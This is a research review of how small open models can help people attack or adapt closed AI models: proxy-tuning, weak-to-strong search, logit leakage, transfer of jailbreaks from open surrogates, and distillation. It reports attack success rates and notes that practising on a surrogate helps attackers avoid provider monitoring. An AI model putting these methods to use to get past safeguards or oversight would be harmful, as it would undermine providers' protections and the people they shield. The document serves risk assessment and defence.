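Llama 2's weights are public, so Liu and colleagues could get every logit they needed. They also tried the method on GPT-3.5, which OpenAI offered only through its API. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, and they wanted to update its knowledge of the news. They used 3,531 multiple-choice questions based on news stories from June 2022 to December 2023.

To make the tuned small model, Liu and colleagues searched the web for ten news articles on each question and trained Llama 2 7B further on them. This set-up was generous, because someone who hadn't seen the questions would have to train on the news in general. They call their version an "oracle" for that reason.

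The API returned log probabilities, which can stand in for logits because only the differences between scores matter. But it returned them for only the five most likely tokens, so Liu and colleagues adjusted only the scores for the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest-scoring letter as the answer. They left out the 1.8 percent of questions where none of the four letters appeared in the top five.

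Steering raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2 to 56.5 percent, or about 80 more correct answers. The small model scored 28.4 percent before its extra training and 37.2 percent after. This is a case of combined uplift, because a much weaker open model improved a closed one, but the gain was 2.3 percentage points on a test where each answer was a single letter.

Proxy-tuning needs the large model's scores for each token of an answer, but OpenAI's API started a new reply with every request and would not continue a partly written one. Liu and colleagues could therefore get scores only for the first token, which limited them to one-token answers.

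The five-token limit would have been a problem even without that restriction. If "Hey" had been the sixth most likely word in the email example, the software would have had no score to add 1.5 to. Steering often depends on raising the scores of tokens that the large model rates as very unlikely. For example, the small model trained on maths problems had learned from its training set to put four hash marks before its final answer, and the steered models did the same in more than 99.7 percent of their answers.

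An earlier closed model was easier to steer. In 2021, OpenAI's API for GPT-3 continued text and returned the 100 most likely tokens at each step. Liu, Sap and colleagues used it to steer Ada, one of the GPT-3 models, and cut its chance of producing toxic text from 51.5 to 11.1 percent, about the same improvement as with GPT-2. The method can therefore work on free text from a closed model if the API allows it. Between that experiment and the one on GPT-3.5, OpenAI's models became stronger and its API gave users less information.

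Xie and colleagues ran a newer test in 2025 on Alibaba's closed model Qwen-Plus. Its API also returned the five likeliest tokens, and the task again had fixed answers. The model had to decide, yes or no, whether one statement follows from another. Qwen-Plus alone got 250 of the 275 questions right. With their improved method and small models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, it got between 251 and 257. The 14-billion-parameter model got 254 alone, so the best pair answered only three more questions correctly than the better of its two models. With ten solved examples in the prompt and no second model, Qwen-Plus got 252.

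Neither GPT-3.5 nor Qwen-Plus produced a steered sentence in these tests, let alone a long technical answer. Some researchers want closed services to reveal more. *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models* (Hiranandani, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that access to logits would let businesses adapt a closed model to their own needs, such as a brand's tone of voice, without handing over private data for fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues also encourage developers to share output probabilities. These requests are commercially reasonable, but a developer that granted them in full, and let customers have the model continue partly written answers, would also make it possible to proxy-tune the model for other purposes.

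### Which large models are exposed

Proxy-tuning works best when a person can get the large model's complete logits for any text. This is possible with every open-weight model and, to varying degrees, with closed services.

The original method also required the large and small models to share a vocabulary, but researchers have since found ways round this. Zhang and colleagues matched each token in one vocabulary to the most similarly spelled token in the other, and their small Qwen model then improved the maths scores of large models from three other developers. In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025) convert each model's token probabilities into probabilities for the next byte, the basic unit in which computers store text. The 256 possible bytes are the same for every model, so this method can combine models with different vocabularies.

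Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* that the same arithmetic can weaken refusals in large open-weight models. They left closed models to future research. The method adds only limited danger, because fine-tuning can remove those refusals too.

Proxy-tuning mainly saves on hardware. Zhang and colleagues estimate that fully fine-tuning their 32-billion-parameter model would take eight graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Steering it with proxy-tuning took two processors with 46 gigabytes each, the same as running the model alone, but slowed it from 10.1 to 7.6 tokens per second. The saving matters most for the largest open models, which few people can afford to fine-tune, although a person still needs enough hardware to run them.

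In that situation, the small models change the behaviour, while most of the knowledge comes from the large open-weight model. Suitable small models have been available since at least 2023, so releasing another adds little to what people can do. Releasing a more capable large open-weight model would add much more. Proxy-tuning can affect a closed frontier model only as far as its interface allows, and shifting the model's choice among four letters is of almost no use to someone who wants instructions it refuses to write.

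## Guided decoding, and what a closed model's interface reveals

Proxy-tuning is a form of guided decoding, in which one model influences or selects another's output. Some guided decoding methods, including proxy-tuning, change the large model's score for each token. Others choose among pieces of text that the large model has already written, which requires much less access and so suits closed models better.

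### What each level of access permits

| Access | What the customer can do | Methods it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Full logits | Read a score for every token, after any text | Proxy-tuning, emulated fine-tuning and contrastive decoding, on answers of any length |
| A few top log probabilities | Read scores for the likeliest 5 to 20 tokens | Proxy-tuning of one-token answers, such as a choice among four letters |
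| Token bias | Add a chosen number to the logits of chosen tokens | Banning or favouring particular words |
| Continuation of a partial answer | Write the start of a reply, which the model then continues | Weak-to-strong search, a few words at a time |
| Finished text only | Read complete answers | Best-of-N: collecting several answers and letting a small model choose one |

Services offer different combinations of these features. OpenAI's API for GPT-3.5 returned a few log probabilities but did not continue a partial answer, while older Claude models did. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can do everything in the table.

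Token bias and proxy-tuning both add numbers to logits, but proxy-tuning calculates new offsets for each token of the answer, while a token bias stays the same throughout. A company that used token bias to make its emails open with "Hey" would also make "Hey" more likely in the middle of a delivery address.

### Weak-to-strong search

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, used small models to judge a large model's text as it came out. Their method works like this:

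1. The large model writes several short continuations of the prompt, each a few tokens long.
2. A small tuned model and its untuned version each calculate how probable every continuation is.
3. The software subtracts the untuned model's log probability from the tuned model's to get a score.
4. It keeps the highest-scoring partial answers and discards the rest.
5. The large model continues the ones that remain, and the process repeats until the answers are complete. The software then returns the answer with the highest score.

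For a partial or complete answer $y$, the score is

$$\text{score}(y) = \log P_{\text{small, tuned}}(y) - \log P_{\text{small, untuned}}(y)$$

This is the same quantity that emulated fine-tuning adds to a large model's scores, but here it only ranks text. Suppose someone has tuned a small model on favourable film reviews, and the large model offers three ways to continue "The film". With invented numbers:

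| Continuation | Tuned | Untuned | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "has a lovely, unhurried rhythm" | −14 | −17 | +3 |
| "drags badly in the middle" | −16 | −13 | −3 |
| "runs for two hours" | −9 | −9 | 0 |

The tuned model gives the third continuation the highest probability because it is a common phrase. Subtracting the untuned model's probability removes that advantage, so the software keeps the first continuation.

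Judging a partial answer is risky, because a promising start can still lead to a bad answer. Zhou and colleagues argue that their score largely avoids this problem. They show that if the small model has been tuned in the standard way, the score of a partial answer tracks how good the answer would be, on average, if the tuned small model finished it. This is only an approximation, because the large model does the actual writing.

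The models also don't need to share a vocabulary, because the software turns the large model's tokens back into text and then splits that text into the small models' own tokens.

Zhou and colleagues first tested the method with GPT-2, which has only 124 million parameters, on two harmless tasks: writing favourable film reviews and summarising Reddit posts. At each step the software kept four of 16 candidates. On summaries, the method clearly beat the alternatives and nearly matched fine-tuning the large models directly, even though most of those models were already better at summarising than the tuned GPT-2. On film reviews, emulated fine-tuning did better than the method when its strength was well chosen. They suggest that changing the mood of a review mostly means swapping single words, while a good summary depends on longer stretches of text. Both tasks were somewhat idealised, because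 the automatic judge that graded the results had also supplied the preferences used to tune GPT-2.

A harder test used 805 ordinary instructions. GPT-4 Turbo compared each answer with one of its own, and the scores below are the percentage of comparisons that the tested answers won, corrected for length. The small judge paired Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter open model that scored 13.2 by itself, with Zephyr's untuned version. For best-of-N, the same pair picked one of N finished answers, where N was the number of candidates the search had at each step.

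| Large model | Alone | Best-of-N | Weak-to-strong search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 10.1 | 13.1 | 13.7 |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 16.2 | 17.6 | 19.1 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 22.9 | 25.4 | 27.2 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 34.4 | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct (closed) | 16.0 | 19.6 | 20.1 |

The last row is a case of combined uplift, this time with full written answers. Most of the gain came from picking the best of four finished answers, which is much simpler than the search and accounted for 3.6 of the 4.1 points. Before the correction for length, the two methods scored almost the same, at 12.5 and 12.6 percent. With a different pair of small models as judge, best-of-four accounted for 2.6 of 3.8 points. Zhou and colleagues describe the search as significantly better than best-of-N on the closed model, which seems to overstate the difference.

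The margin is narrow partly because of cost. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, unlike the chat version, could continue partial text, but it had to process the whole text again for each new piece. Zhou and colleagues therefore had it write 100 tokens at a time, compared with 30 for the open models, so the small models had fewer chances to intervene.

### Selection depends on what the large model will write

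Proxy-tuning can raise the probability of a token that the large model rates as very unlikely, whereas weak-to-strong search can only choose among texts that the large model has produced. If a closed model answers a dangerous request with sixteen refusals, the search will return the highest-scoring one.

Models don't always refuse consistently, though. If a model gives a usable answer with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of getting at least one in $n$ independent attempts is

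$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With 16 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 15 percent if $p$ is 1 percent, and about 0.0016 percent if $p$ is one in a million. Choosing after every few words can steer the text further than choosing once at the end, because each choice builds on the one before, but the model must still write something useful to choose from. Every attempt passes through the provider's classifiers and appears in its logs, so a customer who asks for the same forbidden thing hundreds of times is easier to notice.

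The small model also has to identify good answers. Zhou and colleagues tested whether answers pleased a judge, but left open whether the method works on questions with a right answer. A 7-billion-parameter model with little knowledge of a technical subject may well choose the most confidently worded of four answers over the correct one.

This kind of selection also doesn't require a new small model. The small models in this experiment have been public since 2023, a larger open model would probably judge better, and a person can read four answers without help.

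### The leaked layer

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that log probabilities and token bias, used together, revealed more than providers had intended. The researchers recovered the last layer of two of OpenAI's smaller closed models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20. This layer turns the model's internal state, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, into a logit for each token. They also worked out the length of that list for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and estimated that recovering that model's whole last layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI had given permission for the work, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards.

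The researchers had told the affected companies in December 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. Google changed its API first, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. According to the researchers' blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), both companies restricted requests that combined log probabilities with token bias. The restrictions made the attack much more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never offered token bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

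The last layer is a small part of a model. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, an open model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and an internal list of 4,096 numbers, it has about 131 million parameters, or 2 percent of the total. The last layer alone isn't enough to run a model. The method probably can't recover the next layer, because it only works on a simple linear calculation, and the layers beneath the last one are not linear. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) reaches the same conclusion using different mathematics. It finds that the outputs don't contain the information an attacker would need, so a better technique alone wouldn't be enough.

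Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness. They also showed that a customer could reconstruct the scores for the entire vocabulary from an API that returned only a few. In principle, this would remove the five-token limit that held back proxy-tuning on GPT-3.5, but it would be too slow to be practical. They estimated that one full set of scores for a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo would take at least 1,000 requests, even after a lot of preparation. Proxy-tuning needs a full set for every token, so a 500-token answer would take at least half a million requests.

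The leak did little to make closed models easier to misuse, and it involved no small models. It matters here because it led providers to restrict the features that guided decoding depends on.

### What current interfaces offer

By late 2026, the strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic offered customers less than GPT-3 did in 2021.

As of 4 October 2026, OpenAI's general API reference, *Create chat completion*, still documented log probabilities for up to 20 tokens at each position and a token bias between −100 and 100, with a warning that newer reasoning models may not support every setting. It listed no option for continuing a partly written answer.

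The instructions for particular models are stricter. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, as of 25 November 2026, developers can request log probabilities only if they switch the model's reasoning off. They can't do that with GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in that guide, or GPT-6.1 Sol, so neither provides log probabilities. They can with GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, so customers can still get some scores from fairly recent models, but only without the reasoning that makes them good at hard problems.

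Anthropic gives customers less information and control. Its *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which describes a version of its API that accepts requests in OpenAI's format, stated on 24 November 2026 that this version ignores requests for log probabilities and token bias. Customers also can't change the temperature on Claude 4.7 and later models.

Anthropic has also withdrawn prefilling, which let customers write the beginning of Claude's reply. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, trying to prefill either model returned an error as of September 2026, as it already did on Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) give a similar warning for Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model released on 7 October. A customer can still paste half an answer into a message and ask Claude to finish it, but Claude then starts a fresh reply and can decline.

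| Models | Log probabilities | Token bias | Continuing a partial answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | Depends on the model | No documented option |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | Depends on the model | No documented option |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Mythos 5.1 | No | No | No |

There is less evidence on Google. Zhang, Rando and colleagues analysed log probabilities from Gemini 2.0 in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, so that model did provide them. A reply in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, an undated thread on Google's developer forum, says that Gemini did not yet support log probabilities for customers using OpenAI's request format. Neither source shows what log probabilities Google's current models provide through its own format.

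The March 2024 changes were a response to the 2024 attack, as the researchers say. OpenAI's newer restriction applies when a model reasons before answering, so it may have more to do with how those models work than with security. Either way, nobody can proxy-tune GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 through these interfaces, and step-by-step search has no partial answer to continue. A small model can still choose among finished answers.

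### What customers and auditors lose

Most people who used these features had ordinary reasons. An older Anthropic guide recommended prefilling to skip introductory chatter, get output in a fixed format and keep Claude in character during role-play. Developers can now do some of this with instructions or with settings that guarantee a format, but working software still broke when Claude stopped accepting prefilled replies. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), an update to a toolkit for building AI agents, fixes such failures, some of which had produced no error message.

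Log probabilities are harder to replace. They let a developer see how close a model came to choosing a different answer, which a single reply doesn't show. A customer can estimate this by asking the same question many times, but that costs many times as much. The fixed temperature is a nuisance for researchers too, because they often want to lower it to reduce random variation between runs.

Auditors may lose the most when a provider returns only text. Providers can change a model without telling anyone, and a safety test applies only to the version tested. Finlayson and colleagues showed that outsiders can use the pattern in a model's full set of scores as a signature to tell which model a service is running and to notice when the provider has changed it. Zhang, Rando and colleagues needed only 20 log probabilities to identify the number format behind a model's scores, and found that OpenAI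 had moved from a 32-bit format in GPT-4 to a 16-bit one in GPT-4o. Customers who see only text can't make either check and mostly have to rely on what the provider tells them.

The two teams that found the 2024 leak disagreed about how to respond. Carlini and colleagues treated it as a vulnerability and proposed defences. Finlayson and colleagues preferred to see it as a feature that providers might keep, because it lets outsiders hold them to account. They also pointed out that token bias has valuable and safe uses.

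Both positions are reasonable, and providers can offer partial access. Full access would expose a closed model to proxy-tuning, but a few log probabilities for a finished answer give a misuser very little and are useful to many other people. Providers could also give approved auditors more access than the public. Anthropic already does something similar with old models. When it retired Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2026, it let researchers apply to keep using it.

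## Attack transfer: when a weakness found in an open model also exists in a closed one

Attack transfer needs only an ordinary account, unlike proxy-tuning and step-by-step search, which depend on features of a closed model's interface that its developer can withdraw. An attacker finds an input that defeats an open model's safeguards, often called a jailbreak, and sends the same input to a closed model. If it works there too, the attack has transferred. The open model is called a surrogate because it stands in for the closed model, which the attacker can't inspect.

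An attacker who has a surrogate model's weights can calculate how each change to an input alters the chance of a refusal, and can make thousands of failed attempts in private.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that malicious actors "may" be able to use open-weight models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed models. It adds that such flaws are harder to find through the closed models alone because providers control and monitor their use. The 2025 edition made the claim more firmly, without "may" or "similar". Both editions cite a single source for it. The newer wording fits the evidence better, because whether an attack transfers depends heavily on which two models are involved.

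### Why two models might share a weakness

Different developers train their models on much of the same public text, and probably teach them to refuse many of the same requests. Two models with similar training could easily have the same weaknesses. This is hard to test because a researcher would have to train several models that differed only in their data, and none of the studies described here did that.

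Studying the models' internals provides more direct evidence. Before answering, a model turns a prompt into a long list of numbers, called its internal representation. The model tends to respond similarly to prompts with similar representations. If two models group prompts in much the same way, an input that one groups with harmless prompts may also be grouped with them in the other.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, measured how alike two models are in this respect. They gave both models 10,000 harmless prompts and found each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours in each model. The similarity is the share of neighbour pairs that the models have in common:

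$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{neighbour pairs found in both models}}{\text{neighbour pairs found in at least one model}}$$

Suppose the comparison used three neighbours instead of 100. In one model, the nearest neighbours of "How do I bake bread?" are questions about cakes, pizza and yeast. In the other, they are questions about cakes, pizza and ovens. Two of the four distinct neighbours appear in both models, so the similarity for this prompt is 0.5.

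Angell and colleagues ran 10,329 known attacks on 20 open models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, and an automatic judge scored ten answers to each attack. For every pair of models, they checked how well an attack's average score on one predicted whether it would succeed on the other. The prediction was never poor when the two models had very similar representations. It was also good for some pairs with dissimilar representations, so similarity can't be the whole explanation. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

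An attacker can use a surrogate that predicts well to choose which attacks are worth sending, even if most of them fail.

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) examines what a successful attack changes inside a model. It uses a measure from earlier research called the refusal direction, which is the average representation of harmful prompts minus that of harmless ones. Adding this direction to a model's internal representations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model less likely to refuse harmful ones. Ball and colleagues generated 10,000 attacks for each of four open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. The attacks that transferred best to other models were mainly those that moved the model furthest away from its refusal direction.

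Similarity in meaning between requests mattered much less, explaining under 5 percent of the variation in success when an attack made for one request was used on another in the same model. This suggests that the attacks act on something general in how a model refuses. If other models refuse in a similar way, some attacks should work on them too.

Distillation, in which a student model is trained on a teacher model's answers, could also give both models the same weakness. Angell and colleagues tested this by training open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on other open models' answers to harmless questions. The students' representations became more like their teachers', and attacks found on the students then worked better on the teachers. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the similarity themselves.

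The experiment covered three pairs of open models. It tested whether attacks transfer from a student model to its teacher, but not whether they transfer between two students of the same teacher. Many open models may resemble each other because they learned from the same closed model, and they should share some of its weaknesses as a result.

### Success rates on closed models

In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that attacks found on open models also worked on closed chatbots. Later studies found such transfer unreliable, especially against models with heavy safety training.

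Recent results vary widely. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack*, tested a new automated search for attacks against two of OpenAI's closed models. It succeeded 18.67 percent of the time on GPT-5, where all seven earlier methods they could run scored zero. On the older GPT-4.1, it succeeded 46.67 percent of the time, compared with 43.33 percent for the best earlier method. One of the seven was to make the harmful request directly, which worked 16.33 percent of the time on GPT-4.1, so about a third of the new method's successes on that model may have needed no attack.

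Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) reported much higher rates in *ContextualJailbreak*. They used an automated search to find attacks on gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's large open-weight model, and sent the 40 most successful ones unchanged to five closed models. An AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 5, where 4 means a nearly complete harmful answer that a competent person could use with modest extra work, and 5 means a fully harmful one.

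| Closed model | Scored 4 or 5 | Scored 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 22.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15% | 5% |

Both studies tested GPT-5, but one found an attack success rate almost four times as high as the other's. The attacks, the harmful requests and the judging all differed, so neither figure is GPT-5's general failure rate. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues also tested only 40 attacks, so their observed rate of 70 percent is compatible with a true rate of about 55 to 82 percent.

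The difference between developers is too large to be chance. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 26 of the 40 attacks outright and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 25, while GPT-5 refused four. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues credit Anthropic's safety training. They may be right, but someone testing through an API can't easily tell whether the model refused because of its training or a separate safeguard blocked the request. In either case, a weakness that an open model shared with two companies' closed models was much less common in Anthropic's.

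### Misread images are a different problem

Attacks that use altered images can transfer from small open models to closed ones. In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) made slight changes to photographs so that a model would describe a different picture, chosen by the attackers. They worked out the changes on a group of small open models, one with only a billion parameters, and then showed the altered photographs to closed models. The attack succeeded on 92.5 percent of images with GPT-4o, 60.8 percent with GPT-5.4 and 76.5 percent with Claude 4.7. An AI judge counted an attack as successful if the closed model's caption for the altered photograph was close enough to the same model's caption for the attackers' chosen picture.

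Small surrogates clearly work well for making a model misdescribe an image, such as calling a photograph of a dog a bus. Such errors could be dangerous in a driverless car or a hospital, but no safeguard has failed, because the model has not given anyone instructions it was supposed to withhold. These rates therefore show little about whether a small surrogate can help someone get forbidden answers from a closed model.

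### Does a larger surrogate work better?

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues also found attacks on three other open models and tried the attacks found on each model against the others. The table shows the percentage of attacks that scored at least 4. OpenAI made both gpt-oss models, and two of the four models count as small.

| Attacks found on | Tried on Qwen3 8B | Tried on gpt-oss-20b | Tried on Llama 3.1 70B | Tried on gpt-oss-120b |
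|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | – | 16 | 64 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82 | – | 70 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92 | 8 | – | 6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 70 | 72 | 46 | – |

Attacks found on the other models mostly failed on gpt-oss-120b, and Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer larger surrogates. Their own results give limited support for that advice. Against gpt-oss-120b, the 20-billion-parameter surrogate did four times as well as the 70-billion-parameter one. Against Llama 3.1 70B, both small surrogates did better than gpt-oss-120b. The largest surrogate, gpt-oss-120b, was the best choice only against gpt-oss-20b, the smaller model in the same family.

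Having the same developer seems to have mattered more for attack transfer than size, at least between the two gpt-oss models. This fits the idea that similar training produces similar weaknesses. But the pattern did not extend to closed models. Attacks found on gpt-oss-120b worked as often on Google's Gemini 3 Flash as on OpenAI's own GPT-5.

Robustness may also matter more than size. Ball and colleagues found that attacks made on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters transferred better to a Qwen model with 3 billion than the other way round. The Llama model was harder to attack, and an attack that defeats a robust model is probably more than strong enough to defeat a less robust one.

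Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues sent closed models only the attacks they had found on gpt-oss-120b, so their study doesn't show how well a small surrogate would have worked. Lian and colleagues give Vicuna models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, released in 2023, as examples of surrogates their method can use. If they used those models to produce the attacks on GPT-5, a small and fairly old surrogate was enough for an 18.67 percent success rate.

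*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks found on an extremely small surrogate, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and tried on Qwen3 8B, an open model that stood in for a closed one. The attacks succeeded on 15 percent of requests, compared with 99 percent on the surrogate itself. Success rose quickly at first and then levelled off, so more computing would probably not have helped. The paper is inconsistent about the surrogate, since its methods section names one with 8 billion parameters.

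The tiny model's main advantage was that reaching a 50 percent success rate on it took about a twentieth of the computing needed for a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. That saving may not matter much to an attacker with a decent graphics card, since attacking either model takes little computing. These comparisons suggest that a small surrogate can be good enough, but none of them tests a small and a large surrogate against the same closed model with everything else held equal.

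### When the target outgrows the attacker

A small model can also write the attacks. It sends the target an input and uses the reply to improve its next attempt. Developers often automate this kind of testing, which they call red-teaming, to find weaknesses before release.

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied how an attacker model's success depends on its own ability and the target's in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They tested more than 600 combinations of attacker and target. The attackers were open models without refusals, and the targets were both open and closed models. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts per request. They measured ability by a model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects.

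More capable attackers succeeded more often, and success fell quickly once the target scored higher than the attacker. Panfilov and colleagues describe this with log odds, written here as $L(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which turn a share between 0 and 1 into a number that can take any value. Their typical curve across targets is

$$L(\text{success rate}) = 1.73 \times \left[L(\text{attacker's score}) - L(\text{target's score})\right] - 0.79$$

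If the attacker and target both score 50 percent, the predicted success rate is 31 percent. If the target improves to 80 percent while the attacker stays at 50, the prediction falls to 4 percent. If the attacker scores 80 percent and the target scores 50, the prediction is 83 percent.

A curve fitted to open Qwen2.5 targets also predicted the results on the closed reasoning models in the study well, even though those models all outscored every attacker. So a small model that stays the same while frontier models improve should become a steadily worse attacker. But small models improve too, and a new one can threaten older closed models still in use. Panfilov and colleagues recommend that developers retest existing systems whenever a much stronger open model comes out.

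General ability is only a proxy for skill at attack or defence. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their general ability scores predicted, probably because of heavy safety training. Attacking models' success tracked their scores in subjects such as psychology more closely than their scores in science and engineering, perhaps because attacks involve persuasion. The curve might also underestimate a weak model trained specifically to attack. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that models trained to attack one target often do poorly against newer targets.

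The method of attack also matters. In the study by Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues, a model with only 8 billion parameters wrote the attacks. It found successful attacks on gpt-oss-120b for 40 percent of requests within 10 attempts and for 90 percent within 100. A better search and more attempts can apparently make up for a large difference in size. But gpt-oss-120b was also the main judge whose scores guided the search, so the small model did not do this alone.

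Searching for attacks against a closed model in this way takes many monitored requests. An attacker can avoid most of them by searching against an open surrogate and sending only the best results to the closed model, as Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues did. The small model then keeps trying attacks, and a large open model serves as a realistic target.

### How far to trust the success rates

None of the closed models in these tests is as recent as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, and a new generation can be much harder to attack than the one before. The seven earlier methods that Lian and colleagues tested scored between 4 and 43 percent on GPT-4.1 and zero on GPT-5. But the new method sometimes worked on GPT-5, so a model's resistance to existing attacks is weak evidence that it will resist future ones.

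Automatic judges can inflate the figures. Some count any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, even if the answer is useless. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues used a more careful scale, but their judge was gpt-oss-120b, the same model that served as the surrogate. Their search kept the attacks that this judge scored highly, which would favour attacks whose results it overrated, and no person checked the scores. The results also depend heavily on the score required for success. Raising it from 4 to 5 cuts the success rate on GPT-5 from 70 to 17.5 percent.

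Some automatic judging is more reliable than this. Ball and colleagues' judge agreed with human reviewers in 98.65 percent of cases, but the task was to decide whether a model had complied with a harmful request, which is easier than deciding whether its answer would work. The requests also vary in seriousness. Of the 50 that Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues chose for their search, ten concerned chemical or biological harm, and the rest included misinformation and harassment.

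The tests on open models left out the classifiers that protect many closed services. Lian and colleagues sent requests through Microsoft's Azure service and report that its content filter blocked many of their attacks. They argue that GPT-5 had often begun a harmful answer before the filter acted. But the notice they reproduce gives the prompt as the reason for the block, so it isn't clear that the model had started to answer.

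An attacker can't use an open model to practise against a closed service's classifiers, so an attack developed on the open model has been tested against only part of the service's defences. Practising on an open model may help more with evading account monitoring, because an attacker who tries 40 promising attacks on the service leaves much less suspicious activity to detect than one who makes thousands of attempts there.

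### Attacking the closed model directly

Attackers can get past a closed model's safeguards without using an open model as a surrogate. According to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when they had 10 attempts. The surrogate's contribution is only the increase in success over what attackers could achieve without it.

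Attacks transferred from an open model probably don't succeed more often than direct attacks on a closed one. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues succeeded 70 percent of the time with transferred attacks. They cite other researchers who attacked GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash directly and succeeded at least 90 percent of the time. The two studies differ in other ways, but it makes sense that an attack fitted to its target would do better than one fitted to a substitute.

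A surrogate offers attackers privacy, and these studies didn't measure how much that helps them. A useful test would compare two groups of attackers with ordinary accounts, give only one group an open model to practise on, and count how many harmful answers each group got before the provider closed its accounts. Without such a test, the combined uplift from attack transfer is unknown, even where the transfer rate is high.

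A new small model adds even less, because attackers have had usable surrogates since at least 2023. It would matter more if it were unusually similar to a particular closed model. The experiment by Angell and colleagues suggests that an attacker could create that similarity by training an existing small model on the closed model's harmless answers.

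## Distillation: training a small model on a closed model's answers

Distillation means training a student model on a teacher model's answers. Angell and colleagues used it to make the two models more alike, but it can also pass on ability. Someone who distils a closed model needs access to it only while collecting the answers. After that, the student runs on a private machine and keeps any ability it gained, even if the developer bans the person's account, strengthens the safeguards or retires the closed model.

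Distillation needs only the text of the large model's answers, so an ordinary account is enough. Proxy-tuning needs the model's logits for every word of every answer, and the restrictions that keep people from proxy-tuning GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 don't prevent distillation.

Most distillation is routine. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a briefing from an association of AI companies, describes it as a cheap way to transfer skills from a large, expensive model to a smaller one. Developers often make cheaper versions of their own models this way. According to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank, OpenAI also offers customers tools for distilling its models. Companies object when outsiders distill their models without permission, which they call adversarial or illicit distillation.

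### How a student learns from text

The person collects a set of questions, records the teacher's answers, and fine-tunes the student to predict those answers one token at a time. If the answer to a question $x$ consists of the tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, the training tries to reduce a quantity called the loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln P_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

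The probability in the formula is the one the student gives to the token the teacher wrote next. The loss rises as the student's probabilities for the teacher's tokens fall.

Suppose the teacher answered a cookery question with "The soup needs more acid". Before training, the student gives "acid" a probability of 5 percent and "salt" a much higher one. The token "acid" contributes −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, to the sum. If training raises its probability to 40 percent, the contribution falls to about 0.9. One answer teaches the student very little cookery, but over many answers the student can get better at predicting the teacher's words by learning some cookery. It can also improve its predictions by learning the teacher's style, and researchers disagree about how much of each it learns.

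A teacher's full probabilities would be more informative than its text, because they would show that "lemon" and "vinegar" were also good choices. Closed services reveal few or none of these probabilities, so people who distil closed models mostly train on text.

### Harmless lessons and hazardous tests

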